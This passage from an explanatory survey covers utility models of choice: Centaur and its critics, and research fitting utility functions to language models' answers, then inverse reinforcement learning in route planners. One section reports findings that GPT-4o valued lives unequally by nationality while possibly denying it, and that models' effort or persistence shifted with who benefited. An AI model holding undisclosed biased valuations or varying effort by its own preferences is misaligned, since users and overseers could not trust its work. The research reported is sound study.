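The full network's forecasts follow the rewards when these clearly favour staying or leaving, and follow habit otherwise. So some of the behaviour that Q-learning treats as random exploration is predictable. An economist could add a bonus to Q-learning for repeating the last choice, which would help with the steady 40s. But after the choices 1, 2, 1, 2, each paying 40, the full network gives door 1 a 74% chance of being chosen next, while the bonus would favour door 2.

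### Centaur

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that range from gambling to memory and planning. The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training error, so the model learned to predict choices rather than to write instructions.

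Centaur gives a probability to each possible response. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the response the person made. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives two options equal chances scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The specialised models included a version of prospect theory and several models of reward learning, but also models of how people sort objects into categories, which don't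 need utilities.

The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants in an experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each person. Centaur's input includes everything the person has done so far in the session. If someone keeps taking risky gambles, Centaur can adjust its next forecast, but prospect theory with the same parameters for everyone can't.

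### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from Psych-101. In one experiment that Psych-101 does contain, participants choose between spaceships that fly to different planets in search of treasure. Another team had run it with magic carpets instead of spaceships. A second test added a third option to a task in which people choose repeatedly between two uncertain rewards. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, although Psych-101 has no experiments on logical reasoning. Lower scores are better:

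| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The researchers had fitted the specialised model to the version with two options, and with three it was hardly better than random guessing, which scores 1.10. Centaur had an easier task than the table suggests, because Psych-101 includes similar experiments with more than three options. On the logic questions, Centaur's score corresponds to a probability of only 19% for each actual answer, which is better than Llama's 15% but not an accurate forecast.

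In the study of 44 groups who valued lotteries, the flexible methods transferred worse than prospect theory, but Centaur, which is also flexible, transferred better than its specialised rivals. This is probably because Centaur had more to start from. It was trained on 160 experiments and built on what Llama had learned from ordinary text, while the random forest usually had only one group's answers to a few lotteries.

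### Right for the wrong reasons?

A model can predict individual choices well and still fail to behave like a person over a whole session. In a game with two buttons, where the better button changes halfway through, someone might press the left one 55 times, notice the change, and press the right one 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right for 98 of the 99 presses after the first. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it never switches buttons.

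Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play three games by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one, an option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur had forecast choices in this game better than Llama, but when it played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama came closer to the comparison data. (Those data came from a simulated reward learner, so this game tests Centaur against a model of people and not against people.)

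Another game gives players either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur's choices didn't show this effect, even though the game was part of its training. The last task was a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. It wasn't in Psych-101, and a specialised model beat Centaur at both predicting people's choices and playing as people do.

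Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the game with one or six free choices. They reported that it earned 54.1 points on average, against people's 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. Both results can be true, because a player can explore as much as people do overall without exploring more when there are more choices left in which to benefit.

Other critics removed parts of the text that Centaur receives. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu left only the record of past choices, and Wei Liu and Nai Ding deleted the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Each pair examined four experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that in these tests Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with only the past choices. If that were true in general, Centaur would be following patterns in the sequence of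 keys people pressed and ignoring what the experiment was about.

Oh and Gobet repeated the exercise on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (score of guessing − score with altered text) / (score of guessing − score with full text)

For example, if a model's score on a task with two options worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, it retains 84% of its advantage over guessing. Retention averaged 84% when Oh and Gobet deleted the instructions. When they also replaced what participants had seen and been told with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", retention fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With little more than the past choices left, it was −26%. They confirmed that instructions matter little, but found that past choices are enough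 only in some tasks, including the two sequential ones that Xie and Zhu had studied.

They also shuffled the earlier rounds of two experiments. In one, people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and each judgement was independent of the others. Shuffling hardly changed the forecasts. In the other, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change those forecasts, as it should if the models use the order only where it matters.

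This is fairly good evidence that such models use the content of an experiment, although Oh and Gobet tested their own models, not Centaur. It doesn't show how much of people's behaviour is habit, because the models had never been trained on text full of placeholders, and scoring worse than guessing means they made confident mistakes. To measure what past choices alone can predict, a researcher has to train a model only on those choices, as Fintz and colleagues did. Their network without rewards lost only 2.4 percentage points.

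Some critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind at all, so no test of this kind would satisfy them. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He adds that its makers first called it the first true unified model of human cognition, then toned this down on publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about the spaceship task, in which some participants repeat whatever was rewarded and others work out where each ship is likely to go. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two but has no explicit mechanism for working anything out.

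*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) goes further, arguing that Centaur has only ever done one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, so its success in 160 experiments doesn't show a general ability like a person's. The paper accepts that Centaur may still make increasingly accurate forecasts, which would be enough by Friedman's standard.

### How much size matters

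Centaur is far larger than it needs to be for familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On 38 tasks from Psych-101, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur if they trained enough additional parameters. Training on human choices improved the scores of eight comparable models by 0.19 on average, about ten times the gain from using the largest model in a family instead of the smallest.

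Model size matters much more for new experiments. The same eight models scored from 0.51 to 0.54 on the familiar tasks, but from 0.79 to 1.03 on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. The largest model in each family was clearly the best, with no sign that the benefit of size was levelling off. Of the fourteen trained models, only three beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on human choices.

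More participants would probably not help much, since each doubling of the data improved scores on familiar experiments by less than the one before. Adding new kinds of experiment might help more, but Oh and Gobet couldn't measure this because they kept all 160 experiments in every training set. They recommend using small models to estimate how much of the behaviour in a familiar experiment is predictable, so that theorists can see how much their own models miss. They don't think these estimates have been shown to work for unfamiliar experiments.

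### Lotteries described in words

The lottery contests gave people exact prizes and, in most problems, exact probabilities, but an advertisement or a warning sign usually gives neither. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) used 1,000 pairs of lotteries that a language model had described without numbers. In one pair, option A pays 1 for sure, and option B pays 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise, so B always pays more. The language model described A as appealing for its consistency and B as suited to people who enjoy risk. Someone who sees only those descriptions could quite reasonably choose A. A utility function for money can't predict such a choice until somebody guesses the prizes and probabilities from the description.

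About 31 people chose in each pair. Marantz and Plonsky trained their models on 900 pairs and tested them on the other 100. Several of the models drew on BEAST, the theory behind the winning entries in the contests:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on described and numerical lotteries | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o trained on described lotteries only | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o also trained on BEAST's forecasts for invented lotteries | 0.0123 |
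| Language model asked to choose, without such training | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Learning algorithm using features based on BEAST | 0.0395 |

The theory made the forecasts worse each time. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for the best model and 20 for the one that relied most on BEAST. On numerical lotteries from choices13k, by contrast, the hybrid BEAST-GB predicted better than GPT-4o, with an error of 0.0094 compared with 0.0104. Plonsky helped create BEAST-GB, so he had no obvious reason to want the theory to fail.

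The gaps between the best models are too small to mean much. With 31 answers per pair, the lowest achievable error could be as high as 0.25/31, or about 0.008. The poor result for the BEAST features is clearer, but it may not reflect a flaw in the theory. A language model had to guess features from the words, such as which option had the better worst outcome, and the learning algorithm had only these guesses to work with. Some descriptions also deliberately stressed one lottery's advantages or hid its drawbacks, and a theory of how people treat prizes and probabilities does little to predict how they respond to such wording. A language model may also be unusually good at interpreting descriptions that another language model wrote.

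### Turning a predictor into a theory

A theorist can use an accurate predictor to find out where a theory is incomplete, even if nobody understands how the predictor works. The theorist collects the choices that the predictor gets right and the theory gets wrong. These choices can't be purely random, or the predictor would miss them too, so the theory must be leaving something out.

Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg used this method on games in which two players choose at the same time. The theory assumed that people treat all of their opponent's moves as equally likely and pick the action with the highest average payoff. If one action pays 100 or 10, depending on the opponent, and another always pays 50, the theory predicts that people will choose the first, which pays 55 on average. In the games that only the algorithm predicted correctly, people had behaved as though they disliked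 such risks. Once they added risk aversion to the theory by using a curved utility function, it matched the algorithm and also predicted behaviour well in new games.

Predictors have also led to discoveries that do not involve utility. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to forecast from mugshots which defendants a judge would detain before trial. They then generated faces that changed gradually from a low to a high forecast chance of detention, and asked people to describe the difference. They found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced.

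Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good or bad. A language model called DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people choose the product with more good ratings, and let the most reliable expert settle ties. This rule did better than the theories in the original study, but Centaur still did much better than the rule. In the cases that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend. If x₁ to x₄ are 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, starting with the most reliable expert, a product's score is

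σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

where σ varies from person to person. Say only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the next two like product B. With σ at 0.5, A scores 1 and B scores about 1.4, so B is the likelier choice. With σ at 0.9, B scores only about 0.9 and A becomes likelier.

The new formula fitted as well as Centaur. It adds up weighted ratings and turns the totals into choice probabilities with the logit function, so it is a random utility model. Binz and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people combine simple rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings. They had ruled out only one set of weights (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), not weighted sums in general. They also fitted σ to the same choices they used to judge the formula. Their measure of fit penalises extra parameters, but it does not replace a test on new data.

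Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) carried out such a test in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, the closest thing to a reply to the critics. Three of its authors helped to build Centaur, and another, Younes Strittmatter, had co-written the critique about letting Centaur play by itself. The team accepts that Centaur differs from people in some ways, but argues that a simulator can be less accurate when it is used to find a theory than when it is used to reproduce behaviour. For example, a simulator used to learn whether shoppers care how large the difference between two ratings is only has to match people in that respect.

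The researchers had AI agents design experiments about choosing between products, collect Centaur's answers, compare two theories and rewrite the worse one, for 25 rounds. One starting theory was that people choose the product that is better on the most reliable rating on which the products differ. The other was that they choose the product that is ahead on more ratings. On ten experiments with real people, these theories had mean squared errors of 0.110 and 0.161, compared with 0.021 for the better of the two final theories. Theories that the same procedure had developed from those ten experiments themselves reached 0.018. The starting theories weren't hard to beat, because they ignore the size of any difference. A plain weighted sum of the ratings would have been harder to beat.

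Both theories found with Centaur score products, but the scores aren't fixed utilities. In one, a large enough difference on a reliable rating can settle the choice, and if none does, the choice depends on a weighted sum. The other measures each difference relative to the largest difference between the two products. How much an advantage counts therefore depends on the alternative product, much as a lottery's appeal in BEAST depends on the alternative lottery. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't detect when a theory describes Centaur instead of people. They recommend switching to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move too far from Centaur's training data.

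## Fitting utility functions to language models

Besides training models such as Centaur to predict what people choose, researchers have asked ordinary language models to make choices themselves, and fitted utility functions to their answers. They are interested partly because of an argument that any sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility, whatever its developers intended. If so, knowing a system's utility function might help us predict much of what it will do.

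### The argument from exploitation

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. If the agent starts with an apple, a trader can sell it the banana, then the carrot, then the original apple. The agent ends up with the same apple and three pence less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

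*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the simplest form of the general argument, which was inspired by the AI risk writers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If an agent breaks any of the four axioms of expected utility, someone can get it to accept a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Developers will put great effort into making advanced AI competent, and a competent agent wouldn't accept such trades. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so act as if it maximises expected utility.

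Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects every step. Nobody has found a money pump for agents that break the continuity axiom. A system that refuses any risk of a particular disaster, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be a strange way to spend money, but it isn't a certain loss, because each penny lowers the risk. This gap is probably the least damaging, since theorists have formal models of choice that do without continuity.

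Bales also doubts that developers would remove every inconsistency. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Boards still vote this way despite fierce competition between companies. An inconsistency does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Most real swindlers rely on false information instead, which consistent preferences don't protect against. Making a system consistent in every situation would also take effort and computing power that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets.

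His last objection is the sharpshooter problem. Even the agent with the fruit counts as a utility maximiser if we let an apple have a different utility at the end than at the beginning. We therefore need to know something about what a system values before we can predict what it will do.

Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face. He suggests that if future systems descend from current ones, research on current systems might show what kind of utility functions to expect.

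### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Saying that a model prefers an outcome here only means that it picks that outcome more often.

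They then fitted a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It works like the logit model, except that the random part of utility follows a normal distribution. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = F((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where F(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0 and the fall in poverty 1.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model should then pick the fall in poverty 93% of the time. If receiving a horse has an average of 0.2 and the same variance, the model should pick it over the kayak only 58% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts all the averages and variances until these probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

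Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After each round of questions, they refitted the model and then focused on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes they had rarely asked about. The fitted model has 1,000 adjustable numbers, but it cannot produce circular preferences whatever their values, so unlike the sharpshooter function, it could have failed to fit the answers.

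Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in three ways. As a stand-in for completeness, they measured how consistently a model picked the same outcome when they repeated or reordered a question. To test transitivity, they estimated how likely a model's preferences among three random outcomes were to form a cycle. The probability was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. They also tested how well the fitted utilities predicted answers to pairs they had held out. All three measures improved with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

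They also tested whether the utilities carry over to other kinds of question. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a lottery was closer to the expected utility calculated from its prizes, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the next US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates. In another test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than guessing if there are many paintings, but the utilities still don't explain many of the answers, and the choices were hypothetical.

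The most striking results were about how models valued human lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted the curve a × ln N + b to the utility of saving N people. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there counts as much as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. The same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

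### Wording, order and the chance to say "it depends"

These utilities are robust to many superficial changes in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put pages of software engineering text before the questions. For the two OpenAI models they tested, the utilities stayed strongly correlated across these changes.

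The order of the options matters more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into a 50% preference, and it made the utilities better at predicting held-out answers. But averaging would also help if a bias towards one letter were hiding a weak preference, so the improvement doesn't show that the models are indifferent. Either way, predicting the answer to a single question requires knowing about this bias, which the utility function leaves out.

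In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when language models are free not to choose. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They ranked the values by these stated preferences, and again by the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

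When models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the questions about values, they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Leaving out those answers made the stated ranking a better predictor of the models' choices in the dilemmas. For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because so few definite choices were left to rank. When the researchers put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, its choices often matched the ranking less well. This happened with every Claude model.

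These results cast some doubt on the finding that larger models have more complete preferences, since Mazeika and colleagues accepted only "A" or "B". A model can be very consistent about which letter it gives and still answer "Depends" when that option is allowed. The doubt is limited because "it depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, but less so to whether a horse is better than a kayak.

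Wording that suggests a different situation can have a large effect on a model's choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose whether to buy a premium product. Some prompts contained a cue associated with pleasure, such as buying a special treat, and others a practical cue, such as making a normal purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue was associated with pleasure. Calling the purchase a treat raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%. People respond to similar cues. An economist could reasonably give a treat its own utility, but a dollar on a gift card buys the same product as a dollar in the bank. A utility function fitted without these cues would predict choices badly when they appear.

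### Risky choices by reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared the risky choices of 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They used only three basic pairs of lotteries, but varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation. They also varied whether they stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.

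The language models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, which have been trained to solve mathematical problems, mostly picked the lottery with the higher expected payoff. The choice rates of the leading reasoning models had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of a perfect expected-payoff maximiser. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had chosen lotteries on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. Neither group of models chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

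Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whatever the order or framing, while conversational models often changed theirs. Replacing the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs also moved the leading conversational models much further from expected payoff than it moved the leading reasoning models. When Ge and colleagues compared related open models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain most of the difference. This fits Bales's weaker claim that making systems more competent can push them towards maximising. But nobody was trying to exploit these models, and a lottery with stated payoffs and probabilities closely resembles a mathematics problem.

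To summarise the choices, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with four adjustable numbers. One describes the attitude to risk and another the weighting of probabilities, and both equal 1 for an expected-payoff maximiser. The other two measure how decisively the chooser picks the better option among gains and among losses, with an upper limit of 1,000. These are some of the results for lotteries with stated probabilities:

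| | Attitude to risk | Probability weighting | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Correlation with held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

On these estimates, GPT-5.1 and people have almost the same attitude to risk and treat probabilities in almost the same way, but people are less decisive and choose almost at random among losses. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more standard version of prospect theory, which has a single number for decisiveness and another for loss aversion. It described the choices about equally well, but its estimates for people were 0.04 for attitude to risk and 0.13 for probability weighting, which would make people extremely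 cautious and very poor at using probabilities. Because the same choices fit two quite different accounts of why people made them, the researchers call their fitted model a "descriptive summary rather than a definitive mechanism".

GPT-5.1's correlation of 1.00 on held-out choices is impressive, but those choices all involved variations on the same three pairs of lotteries. So the result doesn't show that the fitted numbers would predict what GPT-5.1 does with a budget or a share portfolio.

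### From answers to conduct

A utility function can fit the answers a model has already given, predict its answers to new questions, or predict how it behaves while doing a task. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, but counts a model's decisions in concrete imagined scenarios as revealed preferences, as do Mahajan and colleagues. A choice in an imagined scenario is still an answer to a question, and a utility function that fits or predicts a model's answers may not predict its behaviour during a task.

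Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested all three with the same models. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven recent language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over policies and over saving various numbers of people or animals. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of those choices were probably easy to predict, since saving more lives usually beats saving fewer, but accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which had no such numbers to compare.

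The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome was among the top third in the model's own ranking, and in the other it was among the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

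| Version tested | Compared with | How often judges preferred the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

The figures exclude ties. If utilities had no effect on quality, we would expect the first figure to be 50%, and its margin of error runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. A small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for good work. The models also did no better when the gap between the two utilities was larger, or when they could reason before writing an essay. The prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't improve their work compared with a competition with nothing at stake.

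Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models. That may be too strong as a general claim. A conscientious human translator might not translate better for a favourite charity either, and the study has no human comparison. The models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences can affect what they do. But developers had probably trained them against helping such causes, and the researchers chose the causes for that reason rather than from the models' own rankings.

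Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist at it depends on the recipient. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could well give up sooner on a cause it ranks low without writing worse essays for it.

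In longer tasks, models also have habits and make mistakes that don't show up in single questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate a model's preferences together with these habits and mistakes, including a tendency to repeat earlier choices and a limit on how far ahead the model plans.

There is good evidence that utility functions fit recent models' answers and predict new answers of the same kind, at least when the models have to choose. The evidence on conduct is mixed, and Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most advanced models. Suppose a hospital worries that a model with GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities would write worse medical summaries for American patients. The ranking is a good reason to check, but the hospital would have to compare the model's summaries for American patients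 with those for other patients.

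## Inferring what drivers want from the routes they take

The utilities in the last section came from language models' answers to questions. Phones record where people drive, so the builders of a route planner can fit utilities to drivers' behaviour instead. Copying the turns drivers make at each junction, without fitting utilities, would require separate records for every destination, because the correct turn depends on where the driver is going. The planner would have no records for most pairs of junction and destination, and when a road closed, the records of trips that used it would stop being useful.

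A reward function gives each stretch of road and each turn a number, usually negative because driving takes time and effort. The planner adds up the numbers along each route and suggests the route with the highest total. The same numbers work for every destination. If they depend only on features such as the speed limit, the planner can also calculate them for a road that nobody has driven on yet, just as McFadden could apply his weights for cost and time to a railway that hadn't opened.

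In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and an algorithm works out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trace the idea to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán in 1964 and note that it was later called structural estimation. That is the economists' term, and Todd and Wolpin's model of Mexican families is an example.

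### From routes to rewards

The version that most later work builds on comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It gives each route a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward:

P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / sum of exp(reward) over all routes

This is the logit formula again, with whole routes as the options. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and adding 1 to a route's reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues chose the formula. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the average features of the observed trips, such as the number of left turns. They picked the set with the highest entropy, the most evenly spread one, so that the model doesn't favour any route more than is needed to match those averages.

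Suppose we have records of 100 trips between the same two places (the numbers are invented):

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 2 | 55 |
| Shortcut | 17 | 6 | 20 |
| Ring road | 26 | 1 | 25 |

We want to know how much drivers mind each minute and each turn. The algorithm starts with a guess, say that each minute lowers a route's reward by 0.2 and turns don't affect it. The rewards for the three routes are then −4, −3.4 and −5.2, and the formula predicts that 32% of drivers will take the main road, 58% the shortcut and 10% the ring road. With those shares, the average trip would have 4.2 turns and take 18.8 minutes, but the real trips averaged 2.55 turns and 20.9 minutes.

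The algorithm therefore raises the penalty for a turn and, for the moment, lowers the penalty for a minute, then makes a new forecast and repeats the comparison. It stops when both averages match, at penalties of about 0.2 per minute and 0.4 per turn. The rewards are now −4.8, −5.8 and −5.6, and the forecast is 55%, 20% and 25%. According to the fitted function, drivers dislike a turn as much as two extra minutes.

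We can apply these weights to a trip that nobody has made. If one route takes 12 minutes with four turns and another takes 15 minutes with one turn, their rewards are −4.0 and −3.4. The planner should suggest the slower route, and we expect about 65% of drivers to choose it.

A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, much as Todd and Wolpin worked backwards from a couple's last year of decisions. At each junction, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. The probability that a driver takes a particular turn is the share of that total from routes that begin with that turn.

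Some earlier methods applied the logit formula to one turn at a time instead. Ziebart and colleagues object with an example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. A turn-by-turn model gives that turn a 50% chance, so the two routes that share it get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Their model gives each route a one-third chance. Which forecast is better depends on how different the routes are. If the two that share a first turn differ only in which side of a small square they pass, they resemble the red and blue buses that the logit formula wrongly counts as separate options, and the turn-by-turn forecast is more believable.

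### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They divided the roads around Pittsburgh into over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. After removing trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

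Given only the start and end of a trip, the route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route, based on road speeds, gave 72.4%. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. Two other kinds of inverse reinforcement learning scored in between. The fastest route was already a fair prediction, and the preferences the model inferred from other trips improved on it.

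The model can also predict where a driver is going. If someone has driven past the turning for the airport, their route so far would be a poor way to get there, so Bayes' theorem lowers the probability that the airport is their destination. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, whole route and destination.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied the same approach to the world's roads, which they represented by about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million others, all made within two weeks by people navigating with Google Maps. Copying drivers at this scale would require a table of turns for every destination, which would be about 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. With rewards, Google can calculate and store one number for each road segment in advance, then use a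 fast search to find the best route when somebody asks for directions.

Their algorithm is a compromise between Ziebart and colleagues' method and methods that need less computation. It accounts for every possible route over the next few road segments, then treats the driver as taking the best route from there. Looking ten segments ahead gave the best forecasts and took much less time to train than accounting for every route to the destination. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

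The main measure was how often the suggested route matched the driver's route exactly. The average car trip covers about 100 road segments, and a difference in one of them counts as a failure. For cars, the results were:

| How the planner scores routes | Nine test cities | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| Reward from road features, simple weighted sum | 45.5% | – |
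| Reward from road features, neural network | 46.3% | – |
| Weighted sum with a separate adjustment for each road segment | 49.3% | – |
| Neural network plus a separate adjustment for each road segment | 50.3% | 49.6% |

The worldwide model matched about 16% more routes than the baseline, whose hand-tuned penalties cover things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For scooters and other two-wheelers the gain was about 24%, but only in the test cities. The overlap between suggested and actual routes grew less, from 69% to 72% of all the road segments in either route. Most of the improvement came from the reward function rather than the new algorithm. When Barnes and colleagues gave Ziebart and colleagues' approach the same neural network and adjustments, it matched 50.1% of the routes in the test cities.

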